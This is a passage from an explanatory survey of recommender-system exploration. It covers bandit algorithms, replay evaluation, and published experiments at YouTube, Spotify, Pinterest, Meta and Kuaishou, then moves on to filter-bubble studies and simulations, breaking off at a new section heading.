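Few others could check this result. If half of all accounts are active on a given day, a test comparing visits on a single day would need about 63 million accounts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.05% increase. Researchers can reduce that number by averaging over many days and adjusting for users' earlier behaviour, but a site like MovieLens would still have far too few users.

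Outsiders therefore depend on what companies disclose. Wang and colleagues say the YouTube test ran for a period the company considers long-term, but they don't give its length, and they removed the dates from their graphs. Mahajan and colleagues give neither a duration nor a number of users. Rising curves in both papers suggest that the gains were not just a reaction to novelty. But in Ma's model early gains can later turn into losses, so readers need to know how much time a curve covers.

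YouTube's enjoyment measure is also hard to interpret. It combines time spent, survey answers and checks on content quality, and the engineers kept its name vague for business reasons. An increase of 0.09% could mean that people liked the videos more or only that they watched longer.

Companies also choose which tests to publish. An engineering team has more reason to describe a method it launched than one that failed, so an average of published effects would probably make diversification look better than it is. Some failures are published, such as interleaving at NU.nl and the lost clicks at pass Culture, but nobody outside the companies knows how many others there were.

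Daily active users are harder to inflate than viewing time, since a person has to decide to come back. An increase suggests that a visit now seems worthwhile to some people who would have stayed away. But it is weak evidence about people who would have come anyway. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, those people can keep visiting while more compulsive content makes each visit worth less to them.

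## Contextual bandits: choosing between the known and the uncertain

The methods tested in these experiments start from a predicted score for each item, and a platform usually discovers that a score is wrong only by showing the item. Suppose readers of a news site clicked on article A in 500 of 10,000 views (5%) and on article B in 2 of 50 views (4%). A greedy system, which always shows the article with the higher observed rate, will keep showing A. B gets no more views, so its estimate stays at 4% whether or not that is right.

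Two clicks in 50 views are weak evidence, because an article with a true click rate of 6% would get two or fewer about 42% of the time. If B's true rate is 6%, the site loses 10,000 clicks over a million views by staying with A. If B's true rate is 4%, the site loses only about 10 clicks by showing it another 1,000 times.

*Explore, Exploit, and Explain* (McInerney, Lacker and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example from Spotify. If two items each have a true click rate of 10% and each is viewed ten times, their observed click rates will differ about 69% of the time. According to a Spotify patent on the same work, *Personalizing explainable recommendations with bandits*, the feedback loop through the training data then tends to preserve the error.

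### Three ways to explore

Researchers call this a bandit problem, after a gambler at a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") who doesn't know which one pays best. In a contextual bandit, the algorithm also has information about the situation, such as the user's age or the time of day. It chooses an action, sees the outcome of only that action, and adjusts its later choices.

The usual measure of success is regret, the expected payoff lost by not always making the best choice. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, define it over *T* visits as

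$$R(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t^*}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t}\right]$$

where *r* is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, *a<sub>t</sub>* is the article shown at visit *t*, and *a<sub>t</sub>*\* is the article with the highest expected payoff. If B's true rate is 6%, the greedy system's regret grows by one click every 100 visits. Choosing between the two at random would halve that, but the regret would still grow at a steady rate forever.

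**Epsilon-greedy** shows the current favourite most of the time and picks an article at random on a small fraction ε of visits. With two articles and ε at 10%, B gets 5% of the views. After 10,000 visits, the standard error of B's click rate (the typical error due to chance) falls from 2.8 percentage points to about 0.9. The method is simple, but it ignores past results when it explores. An article that has done badly over 10,000 views gets as many random trials as one with 50 views, and the trials never stop unless ε shrinks over time.

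**Upper confidence bound** methods show the article with the highest plausible click rate. If the bound is one standard error above the observed rate, A scores 5.2% and B scores 6.8%, so the next visitor sees B. If readers keep clicking on B 4% of the time, its bound falls below A's after about 210 more views. The system then returns to A, having lost about two clicks. With suitable bounds and no contextual information, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of visits, the best possible rate.

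**Thompson sampling** draws a plausible click rate for each article at random and shows the article with the higher draw. If each article's draws follow a bell curve centered on its observed rate, with the standard error as the spread, the system shows B 36% of the time. If the system instead starts by assuming that every click rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, it shows B 53% of the time, because that assumption raises the average of B's draws to 5.8%. Yan explains in *Bandits for Recommender Systems* that the distributions narrow as data accumulate, so the system explores less without manual adjustment.

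### The Yahoo! front page

Li and colleagues wanted to apply the second method to individual users. Their algorithm, LinUCB, describes each user by a list of numbers *x* and estimates, for each article *a*, a list of coefficients $\hat{\theta}_a$ that turns *x* into a predicted click rate. It then shows the article with the highest value of

$$x^\top \hat{\theta}_a + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top M_a^{-1} x}$$

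The first term is the prediction and the second is a bonus for uncertainty. The table *M<sub>a</sub>* summarizes which kinds of user have already seen the article, and α sets how much the algorithm explores.

If *x* only marks which group a user belongs to, the score simplifies to

$$\frac{k}{n+1} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n+1}}$$

where *n* is the number of times that group has seen the article and *k* is the number of clicks. Suppose 5,000 younger readers and 24 older ones have seen an article about retirement plans. With α at 0.2, its bonus is 0.3 percentage points for a younger reader and 4 points for an older one, so the algorithm is much readier to try it on older readers.

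Yahoo!'s front page highlighted one article at a time from a pool that editors refreshed every hour. In May 2009, the company showed randomly chosen articles to a random sample of visitors. The researchers used one day of this traffic to tune the algorithms and a later week, with about 36 million visits, to compare them. They reduced more than 1,000 facts about each user to degrees of membership in five groups. The table gives the click rate that each algorithm's estimates would achieve on the main traffic, as a multiple of the rate for random articles:

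| Algorithm | Learning from all the data | Learning from 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, no user information | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| Upper confidence bound, no user information | 1.59 | 1.35 |
| Epsilon-greedy, separate model for each article | 1.77 | 1.26 |
| LinUCB, separate model for each article | 1.80 | 1.38 |
| Epsilon-greedy, partly shared model | 1.74 | 1.34 |
| LinUCB, partly shared model | 1.73 | 1.48 |

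With all the data, the best version of LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than an epsilon-greedy algorithm that didn't use user information. Epsilon-greedy with the same user information and the same kind of model as LinUCB got 10.8% more clicks than that baseline, so most of the improvement came from personalization rather than better exploration.

Exploration mattered more when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, the partly shared version of LinUCB, which lets clicks on one article inform predictions about others, beat the basic epsilon-greedy method by 20.1%. It also beat epsilon-greedy with the same shared model by about 10%. A platform with a large catalogue and few views of each item is closer to this low-data case. In the tuning data, increasing exploration often raised clicks during learning at first, but too much lowered them.

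### Testing an algorithm on old traffic

Li and colleagues obtained these figures by a method called replay, without running the algorithms on live visitors. They fed the logged visits to each algorithm one at a time. If the algorithm chose the article the visitor had seen, they counted the outcome and let the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise they discarded the visit, because nobody knows whether that visitor would have clicked on the article the algorithm chose. With 20 articles to choose from, replay uses only about one visit in 20.

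The method works because Yahoo! had picked the articles at random, so the matching visits are a fair sample of all visitors. If an earlier system had instead shown the retirement article only to older readers, 8% of them might have clicked, when only 1% of younger readers would have. Replay would then give a score of 8% to an algorithm that showed the article to everyone. If half the visitors were young, the true rate would be 4.5%.

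The choices don't have to be equally likely, as long as the platform knows the probabilities. For instance, if the system had a 5% chance of showing an item, an analyst can count a click on it 20 times. But rarely shown items get very large weights, which makes the estimates noisy, and this method can't evaluate items that had no chance of appearing. So a platform that never explores also loses an easy way to test its next algorithm.

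In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) prove that replay gives the right answer on average if visits are independent, and they check it against live traffic. Replayed and live click rates for individual articles were very close. Matching the results for learning algorithms was harder because the live page followed unlogged rules, such as having to show a certain article at a certain time. They therefore checked whether the ratio of replayed to live clicks was the same for different algorithms. The fitted slope was 1.02 for one pair and 1.11 for another, where 1 would suggest perfect agreement. They consider this close enough for reliable comparisons, though a 10% error would matter when measuring a gain of 12.5%.

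Replay also treats each visit as a separate event, so it can't show how a system changes someone's habits over months. Live visitors often saw the same winning article repeatedly, which may have made them less likely to click, so the researchers counted consecutive views of it as one.

### Spotify's homepage

Spotify's homepage consists of shelves, which are rows of playlists or other items, each with an explanation for the row. The best explanation may vary by user. The patent suggests more social users may respond better to explanations that mention their social network. But if a system treats every combination of playlist and explanation as a separate action, 100 playlists and ten explanations give it 1,000 actions to try.

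Bart, a system from McInerney and colleagues, instead uses one model to predict whether someone will stream an item, given the explanation, the user and the context. Data about an explanation on one shelf can then improve predictions elsewhere. Bart fills each shelf one item at a time and then orders the shelves, using an epsilon-greedy policy to explore. It logs the probability of each choice so that training can correct for what earlier versions showed.

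According to Yan, Spotify picked epsilon-greedy because it was simple to run and made those probabilities easy to calculate. To protect users from bad suggestions, the system explored only among 100 items that another model had already selected as relevant, so items that never reached this set were never tried. Bandits can also mistake unseen items for rejected ones. *Carousel Personalization in Music Streaming Apps with Contextual Bandits* (2020) describes rows that show only a few cards until the user swipes, so the user may never have seen a card they didn't choose.

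*Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent Spotify bandit, which decides how much of the homepage to give to podcasts and how much to music. Steck's calibration method uses the user's historical mix as its target. The bandit instead picks a target for the occasion from a fixed set of mixes, based on past listening, the time, the device and other details. Steck's re-ranking then builds a page close to that target. The reward is 1 if the user engages with any shelf and 0 otherwise.

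The system explores 1.5% of the time. At first the researchers tried choosing exploratory mixes uniformly, but many of the resulting pages were far from what people wanted. Mixes drawn from around the user's usual one produced more successes to learn from and a better model. In an A/B test against calibration to the last 90 days of listening, the bandit raised every reported measure:

| Measure | Change |
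|---|---|
| Podcast streams per podcast impression | +36.6% |
| Streams per impression, music and podcasts | +3.93% |
| Share of users starting a stream from the homepage | +1.54% |
| Total minutes streamed on Spotify | +1.28% |

Spotify put the system into use in March 2025. The paper doesn't report the test's length or margins of error. The test also can't show how much exploration contributed, because the new system used the time of day and the device while the old one relied on average past listening. A comparison with the same model without exploration would be more informative. Spotify's *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation* points out that a contextual bandit is a product feature, so a company still has to run an experiment to evaluate it.

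### Exploring is different from diversifying

Exploration and diversity both lead a system to show something other than its top-scoring items. Diversity makes the current slate more likely to include something the user wants. In the earlier example of a user who wants romance 70% of the time, three action films improve a slate of ten because the user may want action tonight, even if the system has nothing left to learn. Exploration gathers information for later choices, so a system would have no reason to explore on the last slate it ever showed.

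Exploration and diversity are different. A slate of ten untested romances explores without adding much variety, while a slate of famous films from ten genres adds variety without exploring much. Yahoo! had only one highlighted position, so it could not hedge by showing each visitor a varied slate, but it could still explore by showing different articles to different visitors and learning from the results. Spotify's newer system handles diversity and exploration separately, using calibration to set the mix on each page and the 1.5% of choices that are exploratory to gather information. Bart explores, but McInerney and colleagues list the lack of any mechanism to promote diversity among its limitations.

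One slate can also do both jobs, like the pairs of popular and niche items in the model of Besbes and colleagues.

### What the reward leaves out

Regret measures only the payoff that the designer chose. Suppose article A has a misleading headline, and 20% of the people who click on it are glad they did, compared with 60% for B. If the click rates of 5% and 4% are correct, 1,000 views of A produce 50 clicks and 10 satisfied readers, while 1,000 views of B produce 40 clicks and 24 satisfied readers. A bandit rewarded for clicks will settle on A, and more exploration will only strengthen the evidence that A gets more clicks. The bandit's measured regret will be close to zero, even though showing B would satisfy 14 more readers per 1,000 views.

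Rewards based on listening have similar problems. *Deriving User- and Content-specific Rewards for Contextual Bandits* (2019) describes a popular music service whose bandit counted a recommendation as a success if a numerical measure passed a fixed threshold. If the threshold were ten minutes of listening, for example, the bandit would count a playlist left running in an empty room as a success, but not a three-minute song that became someone's favourite.

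McInerney and colleagues ask whether their reward approximates satisfaction, and Feijer and colleagues plan to add longer-term measures to theirs. Other platforms have since combined bandits with neural networks and measured some of the long-term returns. But a bandit learns most easily from outcomes that arrive quickly. If the reward were whether a listener still subscribed six months later, each result would take six months to arrive, and by then the system would have made hundreds of other recommendations to the same person.

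## What exploration cost and returned on large platforms

When a recommender explores by showing a user an untested video in place of a reliable one, the user may enjoy that visit a little less. The benefit comes later, if the video turns out to be good and the system learns whom to show it to. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, using a Google short-video platform with billions of users, and observed that exploration often looks neutral or even harmful in ordinary A/B tests.

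A longer test would not be enough, because the control group also benefits from exploration. Suppose exploration lowers viewing time by 0.1% among users who see untested videos, and the hits it uncovers raise viewing time by 0.3% for everyone. Both groups share one catalogue, so the main recommender shows the new hits to the control group too. Viewing time rises by 0.2% in the exploration group and 0.3% in the control group, so the test shows a loss of 0.1%.

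Too little exploration can also look like a success in a test. According to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese video app Kuaishou tried a new recommender on 5% of its traffic for a week, and both time in the app and seven-day retention improved. But views of videos with little or no history fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in a lighter version. If the app finds fewer new hits as a result, users will notice only after the week is over.

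### Splitting the catalogue along with the users

Su and colleagues therefore split the catalogue as well as the users, so that each of two groups of users could see only its own separate set of videos. The platform reserved slots for fresh and little-seen videos in one group, while the main recommender filled every slot in the other. This kept a hit discovered in one group from reaching the other.

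The researchers then counted the videos that drew many positive interactions after leaving the reserved slots, when they had to compete with everything else. Exploration raised this count by roughly 50% at the high interaction thresholds.

A second experiment tested whether having more successful videos makes users happier. It hid part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks, and the number of satisfied daily users in that group fell. Su and colleagues conclude that exploration increases the number of videos that find an audience, and that users benefit from having more of these videos.

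The argument is weakest where it combines the two experiments. The second experiment shows what users lose when videos disappear, but the videos that exploration adds may be worth less than the ones that experiment hid. A good recommender would probably have found some of the best new videos anyway, and new hits take viewers from older ones.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, report user results from a similar split, also at Google. They reserved one slot for new and little-seen items for a month:

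| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Items shown more than 1,000 times a day | +7.2% |
| Positive interactions with fresh items | +2.52% |
| Time spent on small providers' items | +5.5% |
| Total time spent on the platform | −0.12% |

Providers also uploaded more, and the increase grew during the month. But users spent less total time on the platform, even though the benefits of exploration could not reach the comparison group. Either a month was too short for the larger supply of content to make up for the lost time, or total time is a poor measure of what users gained.

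The split has a cost of its own. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured it at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, by giving every group the same recommender and changing only how much of the catalogue each could see. When the available share of creators shrank from 70% to 10%, viewing of exploratory content fell by 12.3%. Under one of their models, where the value of items to a viewer follows an exponential distribution, a group that keeps a share *p* of *n* candidates loses about

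$$\frac{\ln(1/p)}{\ln n + 0.577}$$

of the value of its best match. For a tenth of a million candidates, the loss is 16%. For a tenth of a billion, it is still 11%. If values are heavy-tailed, a larger catalogue brings no relief at all. Both sides of a real test suffer this loss, so comparing them can still be informative, but the comparison describes a poorer platform than the one people normally use.

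Pinterest's engineers rejected the design partly for this reason, and partly because splitting every catalogue across search and recommendations would cost too much. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative. One group of users sees nothing created after the experiment began. The other group sees new content but loses an equal amount of content at random, so both catalogues stay the same size. Pinterest then compares how many successful sessions the two groups have. The advantage from new content was 24% larger in 2025 than in 2024 in North America, and 49% larger elsewhere.

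This test links new content to users' behaviour in a single experiment. But it withholds all new content, including items that would have succeeded without exploration, and the growth from one year to the next could partly reflect better uploads.

### Exploring with a neural network

Large platforms rank items with neural networks, which don't directly provide the uncertainty estimates that LinUCB uses. A neural linear bandit takes them from the network's last hidden layer. That layer turns each combination of user and item *x* into a list of numbers φ(*x*), and the final prediction *f(x)* is close to a weighted sum of those numbers. The bandit can therefore calculate uncertainty much as LinUCB does, with φ(*x*) in place of *x*:

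$$u(x) = \sqrt{\phi(x)^\top \Big(\sum_i \phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \phi(x)}$$

where the *x<sub>i</sub>* are past examples and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The uncertainty is large when the network has seen few similar cases. A new football clip that resembles thousands of earlier ones gets little extra exposure, while an equally new clip of an unusual kind gets more. Su and colleagues used Thompson sampling, with draws centered on *f(x)* and a spread proportional to *u(x)*. They tested the method live for six weeks and judged it an effective way to explore.

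Pinterest compared an upper-confidence version with a simpler bonus that depends only on how often people have seen an item:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1 + \beta \times \text{impressions}}}$$

With β at 0.01, for example, the bonus halves after 300 impressions and falls to a tenth after 9,900. The neural version raised engagement with fresh content by a further 5.83% on pages that show related items. Pinterest still uses the simple bonus in some places because it is easier to run and interpret.

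Better predictions increased engagement with little-seen items more than either bonus did. Pinterest's ranking model underrated new content because it relied heavily on past engagement. The engineers randomly hid engagement counts during training to make the model rely more on the content itself, and gave it better descriptions of images. Such changes to the model's inputs raised engagement with under-explored items by 18.52%, compared with 3.12% for the simple bonus and another 5.32% for the neural version. A platform may therefore need less exploration than expected if its model is biased against new items and not merely uncertain about them.

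### The value to the user and the value of the data

Exploration might help users directly, by showing them something they come to like, or indirectly, by giving the model better data. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) separated these effects on Facebook Watch. The system looked for creators a user had never engaged with but who were linked to the user's favourites through shared audiences. It then used Thompson sampling to choose among them.

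The engineers divided users into four groups. Two groups saw exploratory videos, in about 6% of impressions, and two did not. In each pair, one group's model learned from the exploration data and the other's did not. Both models had the same amount of training data. The table compares three of the groups with the fourth, which had neither exploratory videos nor a model that learned from them:

| Group | Engagement | Strong connections to creators |
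|---|---|---|
| Exploratory videos only | −0.53% | +0.55% |
| Exploration data only | +0.28% | no significant change |
| Both | no significant change | +3.50% |

A strong connection means that a user engaged with the same creator several times within a set period. The first row shows the immediate loss from exploring. If all of it came from the 6% of impressions that went to exploratory videos, those videos drew about 9% less engagement than the ones they replaced. The second row shows that other people's exploration helped users who did none themselves. In an ordinary A/B test with one shared model, both groups would have received that benefit, so comparing them would not have revealed it.

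Combining both ingredients increased connections far more than expected from their separate effects. Showing someone a new creator probably achieves little unless the model learns from the response and shows that creator again.

The effect on retention was not significant after four weeks. Meta's evidence for a long-term benefit is that strong connections correlate with later engagement, but people who form many connections may simply be keener viewers.

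### Rewarding the discovery of new interests

In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) treated user discovery as a goal in itself. They worked on a Google recommender that assigns probabilities to 10 million items and learns from the rewards that follow. One version rewarded the system for spreading its probabilities widely. Another multiplied the reward, by four in the live test, when a user enjoyed an item from a topic they had not interacted with in the past week. A surprising item that the user ignored earned nothing, because there was no reward to multiply.

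Offline, the two versions produced equally diverse recommendations:

| Version | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Serendipity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 |
| Wider spread | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 |
| Bonus for new interests | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 |

Serendipity is the share of recommendations that a user enjoyed and that came from a topic new to them. In live tests, the wider spread did not significantly improve Google's measure of enjoyment and did slightly worse than a milder setting. The bonus for new interests raised both enjoyment and the number of days people returned. Users who got the bonus also engaged with more topics than the control group, and the gap widened over six weeks.

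A refinement that also marked each discovery in the user's history brought people back even more often. It turned more casual users (those active on one to four days in two weeks) into regular ones.

The researchers suggest that serendipity, and not diversity alone, improves the long-term experience. The equal diversity scores support the claim that diversity alone is not enough. It is less certain that serendipity improves the experience, because the wider spread also lost more accuracy. In a further test, the bonus rewarded new content providers instead of new topics and enjoyment did not change, which makes the researchers' explanation more plausible.

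### Language models that suggest new interests

Recommender systems learn from their own logs which interests go together, so they have little evidence about combinations they have never recommended. A language model can draw on wider knowledge. In *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2024), a language model suggests a new interest and a conventional recommender picks the items.

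*User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how YouTube developed this system. The model takes two groups of videos that represent a user's interests and predicts a new, third group. Running it at every visit would cost too much, so YouTube computes the predictions for all pairs in advance and looks them up when needed.

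Some suggestions had no sensible connection to the user's interests. The engineers first tried standard preference tuning with a reward model. After 5,000 training steps, the share of answers in the required format had fallen from over 99% to 2%. The model also frequently suggested "cat", "BTS" and "toys" because those words scored well.

They then gave the two tasks to separate models. The first still proposes new interests, but it now produces five times as many, and a setting makes them more varied. The second, which was trained on many users' reactions to earlier suggestions, scores the proposals and keeps the best. Because the scores are used only to choose among proposals, they cannot lead the first model to repeat a few popular words.

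In live tests, selection slightly reduced novelty, but the system still showed a larger share of new interests than any other recommender on the platform. Users responded better to its videos than to those from systems built to serve known interests, and they engaged with a wider range of interests than before. Too much training on past reactions could also hurt the second model, as a version with twice as much training produced a smaller gain in satisfaction. The engineers removed the dates from their graphs, so readers cannot tell how long the gains lasted.

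Google has since divided the work in other ways. *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (2025) reports that a model that also takes video frames as input beat a neural linear bandit on novelty and quality in a test of over 30 days. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues use one language model to summarize a person's interests in words and suggest related new interests. To make this practical, they trained a small model to imitate a larger one.

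### Setting an exploration budget

An exploration budget is the share of slots, traffic or short-term engagement that a platform is willing to give up for exploration. Reserving slots or impressions is the simplest way to set one, because it limits how much of a visit can go wrong. Google reserves a single slot, and Meta reserves 6% of impressions.

Platforms can also divide traffic between ways of exploring. Google sends 80% of requests for its reserved slot to a model that can score items with almost no history, and 20% to one that reacts quickly to early feedback. The first finds more new items, and the second finds better matches. When the first model's share fell to 70%, the gain in the number of items reaching an audience disappeared.

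To avoid wasting the budget, platforms also decide when to stop exploring an item. At Google, an item leaves the reserved slot once it has enough positive interactions for the main recommender to take over. Pinterest stops exploring an item once its engagement rate becomes predictable, and it also retires items that are very unlikely to do well. Suppose it retires an item when its observed engagement rate plus two standard errors is below 2%. An item with one positive response in 100 views would stay, because its rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. An item with ten positive responses in 1,000 views has the same observed rate, but it would be retired because its upper limit is only 1.6%.

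Finally, a guardrail metric limits how much a change may harm the platform as a whole. Google tracked total time and accepted the 0.12% loss, while Pinterest applied a strict limit on lost engagement to every launch. A guardrail protects users from careless exploration, but like an ordinary A/B test, it captures all of the immediate loss and hardly any of the later benefit. A strict guardrail will therefore block some exploration whose benefits would eventually have outweighed the loss.

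### When a user has had enough

The right amount of exploration may also differ between users. *UnifiedRL* (2024) describes a video platform where heavy exploration by conventional methods clearly worsened the experience and even led some people to leave. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, define saturation as the point where more exploration stops helping a particular user:

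$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid E]}{\partial E} \le 0$$

Here *E* is the amount of exploration and *U* is the benefit to the user. The researchers looked for the point where more exploration stops increasing the benefit, using old data on films from MovieLens and music from Last.fm. They sorted each user's recommendation lists from least to most varied and checked how often a list contained the item the user chose next. Gains often levelled off or reversed as variety increased, and on MovieLens this tended to happen sooner for users with short histories. The researchers argue that pushing novelty equally on everyone could therefore be unfair to these users.

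The difference between users may be partly an artefact of the method, which marks a user as saturated at the first step that brings no improvement. If variety made no difference, at least half of users would fail to improve at the first step by chance. Users with short histories also have fewer correct predictions, so two successive levels will more often tie at zero, which the method treats as saturation. The measure of benefit is doubtful too, because a system scores well by predicting what people chose without its help.

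Live results, however, suggest that regular users need more protection than casual users. At Google, casual users clicked about as often on suggestions from the model for little-known items as on those from the model that used early feedback, but regular users clicked much less on the first model's suggestions. When Wang, Lu and colleagues used the second model for 40% of regular users and the first for everyone else, the rate of clicks that led to at least ten seconds of viewing rose by 4.5%, with no significant loss in the number of new items reaching an audience. Casual users were also the ones who became more active when Chen, Wang and colleagues rewarded new interests.

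*UOEP* (2024) proposes setting the strength of exploration separately for each group of users. To find how much exploration a group will tolerate, a platform would have to randomly assign people in that group to different amounts and follow them long enough to see who stays.

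## Filter bubbles in observation and simulation

Platforms explore to widen what they show, but the best-known criticism of recommenders is that they narrow it. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the writer Eli Pariser warned that personalization could isolate people from a diversity of viewpoints and content. His thesis can be split into three claims: systems show each person a narrower range of things, people therefore consume a narrower range, and this changes their beliefs. Each claim could be true without the next, since someone may ignore a narrow set of recommendations, or watch a month of one-sided videos without changing their opinions.

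### People who narrow by themselves

In *Exploring the filter bubble*, researchers at GroupLens, which runs MovieLens, tested the claims about recommendations and consumption (Nguyen, 2014). They divided each user's rating history into blocks of ten films and compared the early blocks with the late ones. They left out each user's first 15 ratings, which the site asks for to learn a newcomer's tastes, and ratings from the next three months, when people may still be rating films they saw before joining. They judged how similar two films were by their descriptive tags, not by who had rated them.

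As people went on rating films, the films that MovieLens recommended to them became slightly more alike, and so did the films they rated. But users who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks narrowed less than users who never took any, so the recommender may have slowed a narrowing that would have happened anyway. Users chose for themselves whether to follow recommendations, though, and those who did so for years may simply have been more curious.

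Why would anyone narrow without a recommender? Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, suggest that people learn from what they try. Someone who enjoys *John Wick* has good reason to expect to enjoy its sequel, and has learned very little about musicals. In their model, a user always picks the untried item with the highest value of

$$\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\sigma^2$$

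where μ is how much the user expects to like the item, σ² is how uncertain that expectation is, and γ is the user's dislike of risk.

In the paper's example, four items sit in a ring, each with an expected value of 0 and a variance of 1. The user tries one and finds it worth 0.5. The expected value of its two neighbours rises to 0.25 and their variance falls to 0.75, while the item opposite moves only to 0.125 and 0.94. With γ at 1, the neighbours score −0.13 and the item opposite scores −0.34, so the user stays close to the first choice. A very cautious user, with γ at 2, would stay close even if the first item had been worth −0.5. The neighbours would then score −1.00 and the item opposite −1.06, because the neighbours' lower variance outweighs their lower expected value.

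The recommender in this model gives users information about the part of each item's value that is the same for everyone. This makes it less risky to choose items unlike those they have tried, so each person consumes a wider variety. But everyone learns about the same good items, so their choices also become more alike. Fleder and Hosanagar's model had the same outcome, but because its recommender favored items that had already sold well. Aridor and colleagues add that more varied consumption does not always leave users better off.

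### Varied listeners stay longer

In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) analyzed much more data, about 70 billion plays by over 100 million people in July 2019. They represented each song as a vector, with songs that often share a playlist pointing in similar directions. A listener's score is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of the songs they played and the mean of those vectors, so a high score means narrow listening. Someone who divides their time equally between two Beatles songs with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.97, while someone who divides it equally between a funk song and a Gregorian chant with a similarity of 0 scores 0.71. Shannon entropy over songs would be 0.69 for both listeners, because it ignores how similar the songs are.

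Nearly all Spotify listeners played a wider range of music when they chose it themselves, from searches or their own collections, than when they played Spotify's radio stations and playlists. Listeners whose music became more varied over a year also moved towards their own collections and away from Spotify's selections.

Varied listeners were much more likely to stay. Among the least active subscribers, the share who had left a year later was 30 percentage points above the overall average for narrow listeners and 5 points above it for varied listeners. Among highly active subscribers, it was 3 points above the average for narrow listeners and 7 points below it for varied listeners. On the free service, the most active varied listeners were 35 points more likely to become paying subscribers than equally active narrow ones.

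These large gaps don't show that variety keeps people subscribed. Anderson and colleagues note that keen music lovers may both play more varied music and stay longer. Suppose keen listeners have a 90% chance of staying for a year and casual listeners have a 60% chance, whatever either group plays. If 80% of varied listeners are keen and only 20% of narrow ones are, then 84% of varied listeners will stay and 66% of narrow ones. Diversity contributes nothing to that 18-point gap, and pushing casual listeners towards more varied music would not close it. The researchers compared people who play similar numbers of songs, but that removes only part of the problem, since a casual listener may leave the radio on all day. Diversity also looks partly like a personal trait, since listeners' scores in one July have a correlation of 0.56 with their scores the next.

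The link between algorithms and narrow listening is also ambiguous, because people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same. The Spotify podcast experiment is better evidence because it assigned people at random and still found that personalization narrowed individual listening, at least for two weeks.

Anderson and colleagues also ran a randomized test on 540,000 users of the free service, but they varied the ranking method and did not try to make anyone's listening more diverse. Ranking songs by similarity to the user's taste instead of by popularity raised the number of songs played by 26% among narrow listeners and 10% among varied ones. A team that measures only plays therefore sees the largest gains from personalization among narrow listeners, who are the most likely to leave.

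### Simulating the feedback loop

Few platforms would switch off recommendations for years to see what people do without them, so researchers use simulations. *How algorithmic confounding in recommendation systems increases homogeneity and decreases utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) traces both effects to a feedback loop in which recommendations influence the behavior that the system is later trained on. Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, simulated MovieLens users and found that long exposure to recommendations substantially reduced the diversity of content, which seems to contradict Nguyen's result from the same site.

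In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) offer a way to make sense of such disagreements. They trained a recommender on the early months of real records from 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 Last.fm listeners. Each simulated user then picks as many items on a given day as the real person did. Each pick comes from the recommender's list of 20 with probability η. Otherwise the user chooses alone from a pool of generally popular items (40%), their own past favourites (40%) and unfamiliar items (20%). At the end of each month, the recommender retrains on the simulated choices, including those it prompted. The researchers simulated two years with eight recommenders and five values of η, from 0 (users never follow recommendations) to 1 (they always do).

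At the end of the two years, users who relied more on recommendations generally consumed more diverse items. The difference was clear on Last.fm but mild on Amazon. Amazon purchases as a whole became more concentrated. With one algorithm, the Gini coefficient across products was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. The "diversity paradox" of the title is that individual choices became more diverse while collective ones became more concentrated. But when the researchers held η fixed and followed users from month to month, individual diversity fell steadily, and they conclude that the gain was an illusion.

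The two results are compatible. Suppose diversity scores fall from 60 to 50 among people who rely on recommendations and from 50 to 40 among people who ignore them. Comparing the groups at the end shows a 10-point advantage for recommendations, while following either group over time shows a 10-point loss. "Illusion" therefore seems too strong. Measuring a recommender's effect requires comparing its users with similar users who have no recommender, and in this simulation that comparison favours the recommender. Barlacchi and colleagues report the decline over time at every value of η, including zero, so their simulated users narrow even if they never accept a recommendation, and Nguyen saw much the same in real users.

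The decline at zero also depends on assumptions about how people choose alone, since a pool in which 40% of the items are old favourites makes repetition likely. The measure is also a problem because the researchers calculate each person's Gini coefficient only over items that person has already consumed. A listener who has played two artists five times each scores 0, which means perfectly even. If the listener then tries a third artist once, the score rises to 0.24, which counts as a loss of diversity. Some of the reported narrowing could therefore come from people trying new things. The opposite error is also possible. With one algorithm on Last.fm, the scores suggested more diversity when listeners had mostly redistributed their plays among artists they already knew.

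### What YouTube recommends to partisan viewers

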